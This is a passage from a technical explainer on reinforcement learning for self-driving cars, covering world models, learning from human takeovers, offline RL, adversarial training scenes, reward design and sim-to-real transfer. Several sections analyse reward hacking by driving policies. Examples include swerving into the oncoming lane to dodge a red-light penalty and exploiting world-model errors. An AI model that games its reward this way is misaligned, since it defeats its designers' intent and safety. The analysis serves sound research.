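$$\hat G = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k + \gamma^H\, V(z_H),$$

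where $\hat r_k$ are the predicted rewards and the critic $V$ stands in for everything after step $H$. Imagined drives are short because errors pile up. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, 86% of 15-step drives contain no bad step, but only 37% of 100-step drives do.

*Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the second version of CARLA, which adds 39 kinds of event to the traffic. The learner received exact positions instead of images. After three days of training on one GPU, it could complete whole routes at what the researchers call expert level. Most of the saving comes from running CARLA less, because CARLA is slow and a GPU can compute thousands of imagined drives at once as arithmetic on short codes. A learned model is much less useful when the simulator already runs at a million steps a second.

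*Raw2Drive* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to camera input. The team trained a world model and a policy on exact positions, then trained a second world model on raw sensor data, keeping its predictions consistent with the first model's. The camera policy was trained inside the second model. As with a privileged teacher, the easier problem is solved first, but here the student learns from the teacher's predictions of what happens next as well as its choices.

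A policy trained for high returns can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player did. If the stored driving data contains few attempts to squeeze through a narrow gap, and the model wrongly predicts that they succeed, the policy will learn to squeeze through. Returning to step 1 corrects this, because the car then tries the gap, crashes, and provides the example the model lacked. The crash is harmless in the CARLA simulator but would damage a real car.

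Camera images add the problem of drawing a believable street from several viewpoints over a long drive. Gao and colleagues point out that models that generate driving scenes are slow and drift over time, so they warped recorded features instead.

SimWAM, by Zhao and colleagues, trains its planner together with a video generator that predicts the next few seconds of the recording. The two share features of the current frame, but the planner does not use the generated video, so the system skips generating it on the road. Adding the video objective raised SimWAM's NAVSIM score from 88.4 to 90.3, a slightly larger gain than adding reinforcement learning afterwards. A planner that waited for the predicted frames scored no better and took 1.5 seconds per plan instead of 0.5. Because the policy never practises in the predicted world, it cannot learn to exploit errors there.

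### Learning when a person takes over

Wayve's learner treated the safety driver's takeover as the end of an episode, so it could learn that something had gone wrong but not what to do instead. HACO (human-AI copilot optimisation), introduced by Li, Peng and Zhou in 2022 in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, learns what to do from how the driver steers after taking over.

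A person watches the learner drive in a simulator and takes over when it does something dangerous or pointless. At each moment of a takeover there are two actions to compare, the one the learner wanted and the one the person chose. HACO trains the critic to shrink

$$Q(s, a_{\text{learner}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{person}}),$$

so that the person's action ends up with the higher value. The learner then improves its policy against this critic as usual. It needs no reward function, since the person's choices replace it.

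Under this rule alone, the learner could raise its value estimates by steering for the edge of the road and waiting to be rescued, because actions taken during a human takeover are valued highly. HACO therefore trains another critic to predict future takeovers and penalises actions that lead to them. In the researchers' driving tests, HACO outperformed both reinforcement learning and imitation learning by a large margin, with few human interventions.

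*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), a successor from the same group, assigns a target value of +1 to the person's actions and −1 to the learner's actions that the person overruled. Ordinary Q-learning updates, without using a reward, then spread these values to the stretches where the person did not intervene.

Human attention limits these methods because a person can only supervise driving in real time, and a million transitions take 28 hours. The training signal also becomes sparser as the learner improves, a problem Kendall and colleagues warned about with their own signal. The person must also react in time, which is easy in a simulator that they can pause but much harder at 100 km/h.

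### Learning from logs alone

*Offline reinforcement learning* goes furthest by collecting no new experience. It takes a fixed set of recorded transitions, attaches rewards to them, and trains a policy to maximise the return. This is attractive because car fleets record enormous amounts of driving, which off-policy methods such as Q-learning seem able to use directly.

The trouble comes from the maximum in the Bellman equation. To compute a target, the learner takes the highest Q-value among all actions in the next state, including actions that no recorded driver tried there, for which the network's estimates are only guesses. Suppose a car has nine possible accelerations, each with a true value of 5 points, and the network's estimates are off by about 1 point at random. The highest of the nine estimates will then be about 6.5 on average. This error of 1.5 enters the target for the previous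 state, where taking the maximum adds another error. With $\gamma = 0.9$, repeating this at every step pushes the overestimate towards 15 points.

Ordinary Q-learning has the same bias, but corrects it by trying the actions it overrates. If the learner overrates accelerating towards a stopped lorry, it accelerates, crashes, and lowers the estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so it gets no data that would correct the estimate.

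The usual remedies keep the policy close to what the recorded drivers did. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to the actor's objective, and CQL (conservative Q-learning) lowers the value estimates of actions that are missing from the data. TD3+BC optimises nearly the same objective as BC-SAC, but BC-SAC's critic keeps learning from new simulated driving. Lu and colleagues can therefore let the critic's estimates outweigh imitation in situations the recordings don't cover, where an offline learner can't rely on its critic.

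Human logs also contain very few crashes. At the average American crash rate, a data set the size of Waymo's 160,000 km would contain about 0.2 police-reported crashes, so a penalty for crashing teaches the learner little. It can still learn something from near misses or from logs of worse drivers because, unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can use bad driving as an example of what to avoid.

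### Choosing harder practice

Even in a simulator, a policy that already drives passably learns little from most scenes. Lu and colleagues tested training on only the difficult ones. With plain imitation learning, using the hardest tenth of the data cut the failure rate across all test segments from 4.35% to 3.64%, with 400,000 training segments instead of 6.4 million. Using only the hardest 1% (40,000 segments) raised it to 6.85%, because pure imitation needs many examples of normal driving.

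BC-SAC was much less sensitive. Its failure rate was 3.35% with all the data and 3.38% with the hardest 1%, so it was about as safe with 160 times less recorded driving. However, the distance it covered fell from 95% of the human's to 75%, which suggests that training only on the hardest data made the policy overly cautious.

When the learner has used up the difficult scenes in the recordings, an adversarial generator can create more. It changes the path of one nearby vehicle so that it is likely to hit the learner, which practises against it. A generator that only tries to cause crashes produces many that no driver could avoid, such as a car swerving into the learner's side from the next lane. Every action then earns the same penalty, so the learner finds out nothing about which action is better, except perhaps that driving less is safer.

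Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, filter out these unsolvable scenes. Their method, AlignADV, gives each generated scene to a hand-written driver that knows exactly how the other vehicles will move. A scene counts as solvable if this driver covers at least 85% of the route without crashing. The team then trained the generator to prefer solvable paths to unsolvable ones. In their test set, unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, while the average shortest time to a collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds, so the remaining scenes were still dangerous.

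AlignADV also chooses scenes to match the policy's current ability. Replaying the whole library after each update would take too much computation, so another network predicts the chance $p$ that the current policy will get through a scene. Part of its input is the steering and acceleration the policy would choose in 149 standard situations. Each scene's probability of selection is proportional to $1 - p$, so a scene with a 30% chance of success is chosen seven times as often as one with a 90% chance. The predictor is right only 73% of the time overall, but the policy does fail in 88.5% of the scenes where it predicts failure is most likely.

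The learner used TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and practised on 382 nine-second scenes from Waymo recordings. The table shows how much practice the learner needed to bring its crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, and its crash rate on 98 other scenes after a million steps (28 hours) of practice.

| Practice scenes | Steps to get below 16% | Hours of driving | Final crash rate | Final crash rate against an adversary |
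|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | not reached | – | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Adversary that only seeks crashes | 950,002 | 26.4 | 16.0% | 35.8% |
| Solvable scenes, random order | 692,842 | 19.2 | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| Solvable scenes, matched to ability | 564,274 | 15.7 | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Mei and colleagues report the last row as a saving of 40.6% of the training steps. That figure depends heavily on the 16% threshold, which the ordinary adversary crossed only near the end of its run. The saving was 32% when measured by the time needed to reach an average route completion of 75%. The lower final crash rate is the firmer result, though it amounts to about four fewer crashes in 98 scenes.

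The count also leaves out the preparation. The predictor learned from test drives by policies saved at different stages of training, and its inputs include the judgements of two expert policies, so all of these policies had to be trained first. The training run is only 28 hours of simulated driving, so the preparation could easily use more than the 11 hours saved. It is worthwhile if one predictor can serve many later training runs, or if each hour of practice takes a lot of computation, as it does with rendered images.

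## Does maximising the reward produce good driving?

Maximising the reward does not reliably produce good driving. Reinforcement learning produces a policy that scores well on the reward its designers wrote, and nobody has written a reward that fully captures good driving. Some policies exploit gaps in the reward. Others follow the rules they were trained on but fail tests that use different rules. Policies that practise only among copies of themselves can learn habits that don't work with people.

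### How weights add up to a risky overtake

Most driving rewards combine progress, collisions, lane position, comfort and traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues, who trained self-play policies on the map of Tartu, followed GIGAFLOW's pattern and drew new weights for each simulated driver. With $v$ for the speed in m/s, their main terms are:

| Concern | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 |
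| Collisions | Hitting a vehicle or the road edge | $-w(1+0.1v)$, with $w$ from 0 to 1 |
| Lane position | Driving against the lane's direction | up to −0.025 per decision |
| Comfort | Accelerating or braking at more than 3 m/s² | up to −0.01 per decision |
| Traffic rules | Crossing a stop line on red | 0 to −1 |

Each reward weight looks sensible alone, but the total reward can favour a dangerous manoeuvre. For example, a car might be stuck behind a street sweeper doing 12 km/h on a road with a 36 km/h limit. Waypoints are 50 m apart, and the car makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds. Its reward has the highest weights for collisions and comfort, and the median lane-direction weight of 0.0025.

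| | Wait | Overtake | Overtake and crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints reached | +0.50 | +1.25 | 0 |
| One second of hard acceleration | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Four seconds in the oncoming lane | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Head-on collision at 36 km/h | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.05 | −2.20 |

If $p$ is the chance of a crash, overtaking scores higher on average when

$$1.05\,(1-p) - 2.20\,p > 0.50,$$

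which holds for any $p$ below 17%. Lowering that threshold to one crash in 1,000 overtakes would take a collision penalty of about 550 instead of 2, and penalties that large make learning very slow.

The other weights matter too. With the lane-direction weight at its maximum, spending four seconds in the oncoming lane reduces the reward by a full point, so waiting earns more than passing. Sisask and colleagues tested their policies at the maximum weights, yet 3 of one policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles in CARLA happened while it was overtaking in the oncoming lane.

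### Eight checks for a reward

Knox, Allievi and colleagues did similar arithmetic on published rewards in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers, including those that introduced CARLA and Wayve's lane-following car, and examined ten closely, usually after asking the researchers for missing details. The first four of their eight checks identify faults, and the last four give warnings.

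| Check | Problem it looks for | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewarding a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | Ranking two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank crashing halfway above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | All 9 rewards |
| 4. Loopholes | Encouraging behaviour nobody wants | A rally car that never cuts a corner |
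| 5. Missing outcomes | Ignoring something that matters | Passenger comfort |
| 6. Double counting | Scoring one outcome twice | Separate penalties for crashes and repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the policy drives well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Leaving out the reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

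Shaping speeds up learning by rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the lane. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an erratic driver. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely examined papers with shaping discussed such a guarantee. Wayve's reward, the distance driven until the safety driver takes over, was one of only four rewards without any shaping.

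The original CARLA reward can score a car that crashes higher than one that stays parked. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns about 500 points, while a parked car earns none.

For the third check, Knox and colleagues find the crash risk at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. With $G$ for the total reward of a drive,

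$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-p)\,G_{\text{success}} + p\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Under Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing an intersection (1 for success, −10 for a collision and a small penalty per step), a car that stays put until the 20-second limit loses 1 point. One that crosses in five seconds earns 0.75, and one that crashes halfway gets about −10.1, so the reward favours going at any crash risk below 16%. The strictest of the nine rewards would still accept a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. (They exempt the rally game from this comparison.)

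High collision penalties can teach a partly trained car to stand still, which is one argument for low ones. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves.

A reward that fails the third check can still produce a careful driver. At GIGAFLOW's most cautious setting, a trip with three waypoints and a goal earns 4 points, and a crash at 36 km/h loses 4. Crashing halfway therefore scores about −2, so driving still scores better on average than parking even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. Yet cautious copies of the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents, because the policy can avoid most crashes with little loss of progress. The check measures how much risk the reward permits, which can be much more than the trained policy takes.

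Even progress is hard to score. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both cover half the distance on average, but most passengers would prefer the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, since governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the right balance depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

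Designers can also randomise the weights of the reward terms instead of fixing one balance, as GIGAFLOW did, or use only a few terms, as *CaRL* (2025) did. CaRL's best model scored 93.1 on nuPlan, against GIGAFLOW's 93.8, after a thousandth as many training transitions.

### A policy for the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, and they reported their progress in August 2026. Their map has 436 km of lanes. Each training episode puts 32 vehicles in a 200 m square for 20 to 40 seconds, along with up to 48 stationary vehicles and some pedestrians on fixed paths. Early policies took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so the team added a limit on tyre grip.

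They trained two networks of about 600,000 weights each, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's size. After 630 years of driving for the simpler network and 57 for the Transformer, both scored far below GIGAFLOW:

| Test | Simpler network | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |

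Collisions explain little of the gap in CARLA, where the Transformer hit other road users about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did. The policies mostly lost points by leaving the route, getting stuck and breaking traffic rules. They left the route in 45% of runs, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint, and got stuck in 17%. Some stopped midway through tight turns despite having enough room, probably because, unlike GIGAFLOW, they had never trained on CARLA's maps.

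### Reward hacking and mismatched rules

The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer and found two quite different causes.

About 16% were *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction and penalises a car for touching it. Some cars avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line.

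The reward weights show why this can increase the total reward. At the settings used for testing, touching the red line loses the car 1 point. A second in the oncoming lane loses it about 0.25 points, if the simulator compares the car's heading with the lane it is in. Waiting ten seconds can make the car miss two waypoints, worth 0.5 points. GIGAFLOW's red-light penalty is very similar, but its policy ran few red lights, and Sisask and colleagues do not explain the difference.

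The other 84% occurred because the training and test rules differed. These cars crossed the line legally, but the light turned red before they had fully entered the junction. CARLA counts that as a violation, but the Tartu simulator does not. The policy was following the rule it had learned, so the remedy is to make the two rules match. Fixing reward hacking instead requires a better reward, such as one with a further penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

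The reward had no penalty for driving past a stop sign, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs and the team treated them all as yield signs. CARLA requires a full stop at stop signs. Of 117 violations, 62% occurred when no other vehicle was there or the car had no need to give way. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

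A reward for yielding would be hard to write because the team has not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded.

### Conventions that people don't share

The team also staged 63 encounters between a vehicle on a main road and one arriving from a side road with a stop line. The same policy drove both vehicles, and they never collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one case. The policy had learned to settle which vehicle goes first without using the stop line, which human drivers rely on.

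Self-play encourages this because the reward often doesn't favour one convention over another. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep right or both keep left, and crash otherwise. If a fraction $q$ of oncoming drivers keep right, then keeping right is safer whenever $q$ is above one half. In self-play, the oncoming drivers are copies of the learner, so a small early majority for either side grows until every copy agrees. Copies that all keep left earn the same reward as copies that all keep right, but they would crash on a road where people keep right.

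An agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, according to *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts driving, where drivers have to coordinate, with games such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and self-play alone produces strong play against any opponent. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also warns that self-play policies often overfit to their own behaviour.

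Discounting adds a further difference from people, because it makes a policy hurry even when nobody needs it to.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a small amount of human driving to steer self-play towards human conventions. They first trained a policy, the *anchor*, to copy recorded drivers from Waymo's data, and then froze it. They trained the driving policy from scratch with PPO self-play, using a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and penalised it for differing from the anchor:

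$$J(\pi) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi$ the policy in training, $o$ an observation from the policy's own driving, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the anchor slows down for a merging car 90% of the time. A policy that slows down 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.37, and one that slows down 10% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. If the reward favours neither choice, the penalty pushes the policy towards the human one.

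Training took 20 billion transitions, or 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer GPU. The team then tested each policy in 10,000 new scenes, where the other road users replayed recorded human movements:

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
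| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| SMART, an imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The collisions also became milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% without the anchor to 2.0% with it. The anchored policy took longer to finish a scene, averaging 64 steps against 38 for self-play alone.

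The anchor roughly doubled how often the car left the road. In the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The "30 minutes" figure also leaves out some human input, because the maps, starting positions and goals in the training scenes come from Waymo's recordings.

### A larger model as a reference

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a much stronger model of human driving. This reference model is a network that predicts the movements of everyone in a scene, the way a language model predicts the next word. It has about 3.2 million weights and takes the whole scene as input, while the policy being trained has only 65,000 weights and takes in only what is near its own car.

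The policy gets an added reward for each action that the reference model predicts is likely for a human, and a KL penalty keeps its probabilities close to the model's. The policy trained for a billion steps, which is three to six years of driving, depending on whether a step lasts 0.1 or 0.2 seconds.

Chang and colleagues measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). In this test, a model receives the first second or so of a recorded scene and simulates the road users for the next eight seconds, 32 times. The test estimates how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the spread of the simulated runs, and combines measures such as speed, distance to others and collisions into a score between 0 and 1.

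| Policy | Realism (WOSAC) | Distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| Self-play anchored to a small copy of human driving | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| Self-play anchored to the reference model | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| SMART, imitation | 0.720 | 1.8 m |
| CAT-K, imitation | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

Most of the gain in realism came from the KL penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the reward for likely actions to the ordinary task reward did not improve realism (0.69 against 0.70), while adding the KL penalty raised it to 0.73. Removing the goal reward as well gave 0.74, so the anchored policy drove realistically without a reward for reaching its goal.

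The two studies found different benefits from using a simple copy of human driving. It raised realism by 0.006 for Chang and colleagues, but from 0.680 to 0.725 for Cornelisse and colleagues, who trained for 20 times as many steps in a different simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that Chang and colleagues' main experiment replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training, which makes it hard to isolate the copy's effect.

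### The case for doing without human data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that naturalistic driving can emerge from self-play alone. Their main evidence is GIGAFLOW's score of 0.62 on WOSAC, achieved without having seen Waymo's maps or any human driving. It beat five of the ten trained models in their comparison, most of which had learned by imitation.

GIGAFLOW's 0.62 is less impressive beside the other scores in that comparison, since it is only about halfway between the 0.50 of a policy that never moves and the 0.72 of recorded human driving. It did very well on collisions but poorly on speed, scoring 0.26 while the trained models scored between 0.33 and 0.48, which fits the tendency of self-play policies to hurry. A simple rule, not the policy, moved the pedestrians. Adding a little random noise to everyone's positions raised the overall score by two points.

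GIGAFLOW used the 2023 version of the metric, so its 0.62 cannot be compared directly with the later scores of Cornelisse and Chang and their colleagues.

Cornelisse and colleagues object that GIGAFLOW avoided alien behaviour only through nine individually tuned reward terms and a lot of randomisation. Human knowledge therefore entered through the reward instead of through recordings of human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that combining such recordings with self-play could make policies more robust.

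WOSAC measures similarity to recordings, not how good the driving is. Chang and colleagues show a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and their policy drove safely straight on. WOSAC gave the policy a low map score for this. When sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, models that repeat the collision score better on WOSAC. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of human data. In their own main test, the other drivers are replayed and cannot react to the policy, so the test cannot show whether a person would understand what the car is about to do.

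## What stands between a simulator-trained driver and public roads?

A policy that drives well in a simulator usually drives worse in a real car, a loss of performance called the *sim-to-real gap*. The real car responds differently to the controls, its sensors make errors, and the people around it don't behave like simulated traffic. A few teams have narrowed the gap enough to drive full-size vehicles, mostly at low speed with a person ready to take over. Removing that person requires evidence that the policy is safe, and collecting that evidence takes far more driving than all of these tests combined.

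### Where the simulator and the road differ

A steering command that keeps one vehicle in its lane can take another out of it. At low speed, a vehicle turns on a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\beta},$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\beta$ is the angle of the front wheels. A car with $L = 2.7$ m takes a bend of 20 m radius with its wheels at 7.7°. A delivery van with $L = 3.67$ m and the same wheel angle turns on a 27 m circle and runs wide. Other properties matter too. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists mass, air resistance, engine output, engine inertia and tyre grip as parameters that change how a car responds.

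An object-level policy trains on exact positions, but a real car has to estimate them from its sensors, which adds errors. If the estimated direction of a parked car 30 m ahead is off by one degree, the parked car appears about half a metre to one side, possibly in the lane. Real roads also look different from the simulator, so some teams train camera policies partly on real images.

Other people are probably the hardest part of driving to simulate. Tyre grip is a single number, so an engineer who doesn't know it can try many values, but no short list of numbers describes human behaviour. Scripted cars don't react as people do, and copies of one policy can settle on conventions that people don't share.

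### Randomising the simulator

The standard answer to differences in dynamics and appearance is *domain randomisation*. Engineers draw new simulator settings $\xi$ for every practice drive and train one policy to do well on average across all of them:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\xi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big]$$

The simulator settings that are randomized during training can include tyre grip and steering delay, or the weather, brightness and blur in the camera image. If the range is wide enough, the real road should resemble another random variation of the simulator.

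Training on a range of road conditions can make a policy more cautious. A car travelling at speed $v$ on a road with grip $\mu$ needs $v^2/(2\mu g)$ metres to stop, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, that is 12 m on a dry road with a grip of 0.8 and 25 m on a wet one with a grip of 0.4. A policy that has practised only on dry roads brakes too late in the rain. One that has practised on both, but cannot tell them apart, has to brake 25 m ahead every time. A policy with memory could work out the grip from how the car responded to earlier braking. On ice with a grip of 0.1, stopping takes 98 m, and a policy that never practised on anything so slippery has not learned to brake that early.

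The evidence for randomisation is encouraging but mixed. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes an experiment on a scaled testbed in which a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time through a roundabout by 5% compared with a policy trained without noise. Wu and colleagues found that varying the simulated cars' motion made their policies more robust, but they write that randomisation alone doesn't close the gap between simulated and real tyre friction, suspension and aerodynamics.

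### A parking lot

In *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Folkers, Rick and Büskens (2019) moved a PPO policy from a simulated parking lot to a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The policy received seven numbers, such as the car's speed and the relative position of its next target, along with a coarse grid of obstacles and drivable ground. It set the acceleration and how fast the front wheels turned. The simulator used the same geometry as the turning-circle formula above and ended any drive that exceeded 12 km/h.

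Folkers and colleagues trained one policy to drive through a target and another to stop at one. Training took at most 5.7 million steps, or 159 hours of driving. In 10,000 simulated tasks, the first policy reached its target 90.7% of the time and crashed in 6.1% of tasks, while the second succeeded in 80.8% and crashed in 11.5%. They say many of the crashes came from starting positions that would have triggered an emergency brake in a real car.

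In the real parking lot, the combined controller circled the area five times, kept to the middle of the lane, steered around an obstacle and stopped in front of a blockage. The gap between simulation and reality was narrow here because simple geometry describes a slow car's motion well and laser scanners measured the obstacles directly. The controller also treated every other vehicle as stationary, which is more reasonable in a parking lot than on a street.

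### From simulated images to a real camera

The gap between simulation and real roads is wider for a policy that drives from camera images. Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, trained ten versions of such a policy in CARLA and tested them in a full-size car on nine routes totalling about 2.5 km. Each version trained on roughly 100 million frames, or 115 days of simulated driving.

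The policy controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed. The policy received a small image from one front camera and a second image with each pixel labelled as road, road marking or anything else. A separate network, the only component trained on real images, produced the labels. The simulated streets contained no moving cars or pedestrians, so the policy had never learned to react to them. On the real routes, a safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky, and the team measured the share of the distance the car covered without help.

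Randomising the simulator's appearance clearly helped over more than 400 drives. The standard training setup varied the weather and rendering quality, and added noise, blur and brightness changes to the images. The version with less of this variation learned faster in simulation but was the worst of the ten on the road.

Randomising the dynamics did not help. Two policies trained with varying speeds, steering responses, delays and measurement noise both drove poorly in the real car. The one with memory did slightly worse, although memory should help a policy infer the car's dynamics. Osiński and colleagues suspect that their randomisation ranges were a poor match for the real car, or that the larger networks overfitted. Their baseline simulator already copied the real car's maximum steering angle and steering delay, which may have left less for randomisation to fix.

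Failures outside the simulator can come from specific details of its maps and rewards. CARLA's first two towns have only double-line road markings, and policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. Adding maps with single lines fixed this. On one simulated bend, the checkpoints were so far apart that the straight line between them crossed the kerb. The reward encouraged the policy to follow that line, and the real car drove over the kerb. Better transfer would not have prevented this, because the policy did what the reward had taught it to do.

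Simulated scores also predicted road performance poorly among the versions that drove decently. Comparing each version's steering with a human's on recorded drives predicted it better, though the team calls this evidence statistically weak.

### Translating inputs and outputs

Some teams keep the policy in the simulated world it was trained in and translate between that world and the real one. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for the dynamics by keeping a real vehicle aligned with a virtual one. The deviation between the two stayed small without further training, but the researchers left higher speeds for later work.

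*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) translated both the inputs and the outputs of a driving policy for an electric Ford van. The policy had learned in CARLA from a map-like overhead image, so a program builds such an image from the van's front camera by labelling each pixel and projecting it onto the ground, assuming that the road is flat. With the camera 1.7 m above the road, a point 20 m ahead appears 4.9° below the horizon. If the van's nose dips by one degree under braking and the program doesn't correct for it, the program places the same point 25 m ahead.

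The resulting images are crude. In a test on CARLA frames, the projected road overlapped the true road by only 35%, and the overlap for vehicles, pedestrians and lane lines was close to zero. The policy therefore trained for another 500,000 steps on projected images to adapt to them.

The policy chooses a curvature and a speed, and a program in the van converts the curvature to a steering angle. For a bend with a 20 m radius, the van needs 10.4° of steering, and a car with a shorter wheelbase would need 7.7°. Adapting the system to a new vehicle takes about 30 minutes of measurement.

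In simulation, each change reduced performance. The policy completed 57% of its 3 km routes with perfect overhead images and direct control, 37% with the new outputs, and 27% when projected images also replaced the perfect ones. The unadapted policy completed 20% with projected images, so the whole adaptation added about two completed drives in every 30.

Success rates were much higher on the real van because the tasks were much easier. In 20 trials of each task, the van successfully followed another vehicle 18 times, passed a stationary obstacle 16 times and handled a stop sign 15 times. Fifteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. The safety driver had to intervene in four of the stop-sign trials.

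Huang and colleagues also tested a second policy, trained with a less informative reward, using the same translation programs. It succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials. The better policy's reward came partly from a vision-language model, used in training to check whether the scene matched descriptions such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. The model doesn't run on the van because it would be too slow.

The researchers divide the gap into sensing and dynamics, which their programs address, and new road layouts and denser traffic, which the programs don't. In four simulated towns where the policy hadn't trained, its success rate fell to between 0% and 10%, with or without the translation.

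### A hundred cars on a highway

In the largest road trial, the learned policy had a much narrower task: smoothing stop-and-go traffic. In such traffic, one driver brakes, the next brakes slightly harder, and the wave of braking grows as it travels backwards. If each driver enlarges a dip in speed by 5%, a 2 km/h dip grows to 6.5 km/h after 24 cars. A car that keeps a steadier speed can damp the wave for everyone behind it.

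In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium sent 100 cars with learned speed controllers onto Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes one class of controller that set the car's acceleration directly and another that worked through its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and following distance. A person still steered in both cases. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the team trained more than 150 drivers, who followed two fixed routes past a stretch of highway monitored by almost 300 cameras.

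The training simulator had one lane. The car at the front replayed a speed recording from the same highway. The learning car drove behind it, followed by simulated human drivers that used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Random noise in the simulated drivers' acceleration set off the waves. This design avoided much of the sim-to-real gap because the front car's motion was real and the learning car controlled only its speed. But a single lane leaves out cut-ins, which become more likely on a real highway when a car opens a gap.

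On the road, a central server also sent each car a target speed based on traffic further ahead. The server's data covered road sections of 500 to 800 m and arrived about three minutes late, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 km in that time. *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*, a research note from the state's transport department (Caltrans), concludes that a good controller follows this advice without falling too far behind the traffic.

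The fleet drove in the morning rush hour for five days. According to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), a review, the team reported smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers. Because traffic varies from day to day, one week is limited evidence of the size of the effect. The trial does show that learned control can work in dense public traffic when the task is narrow and a person remains at the wheel.

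### Self-play policies on the road

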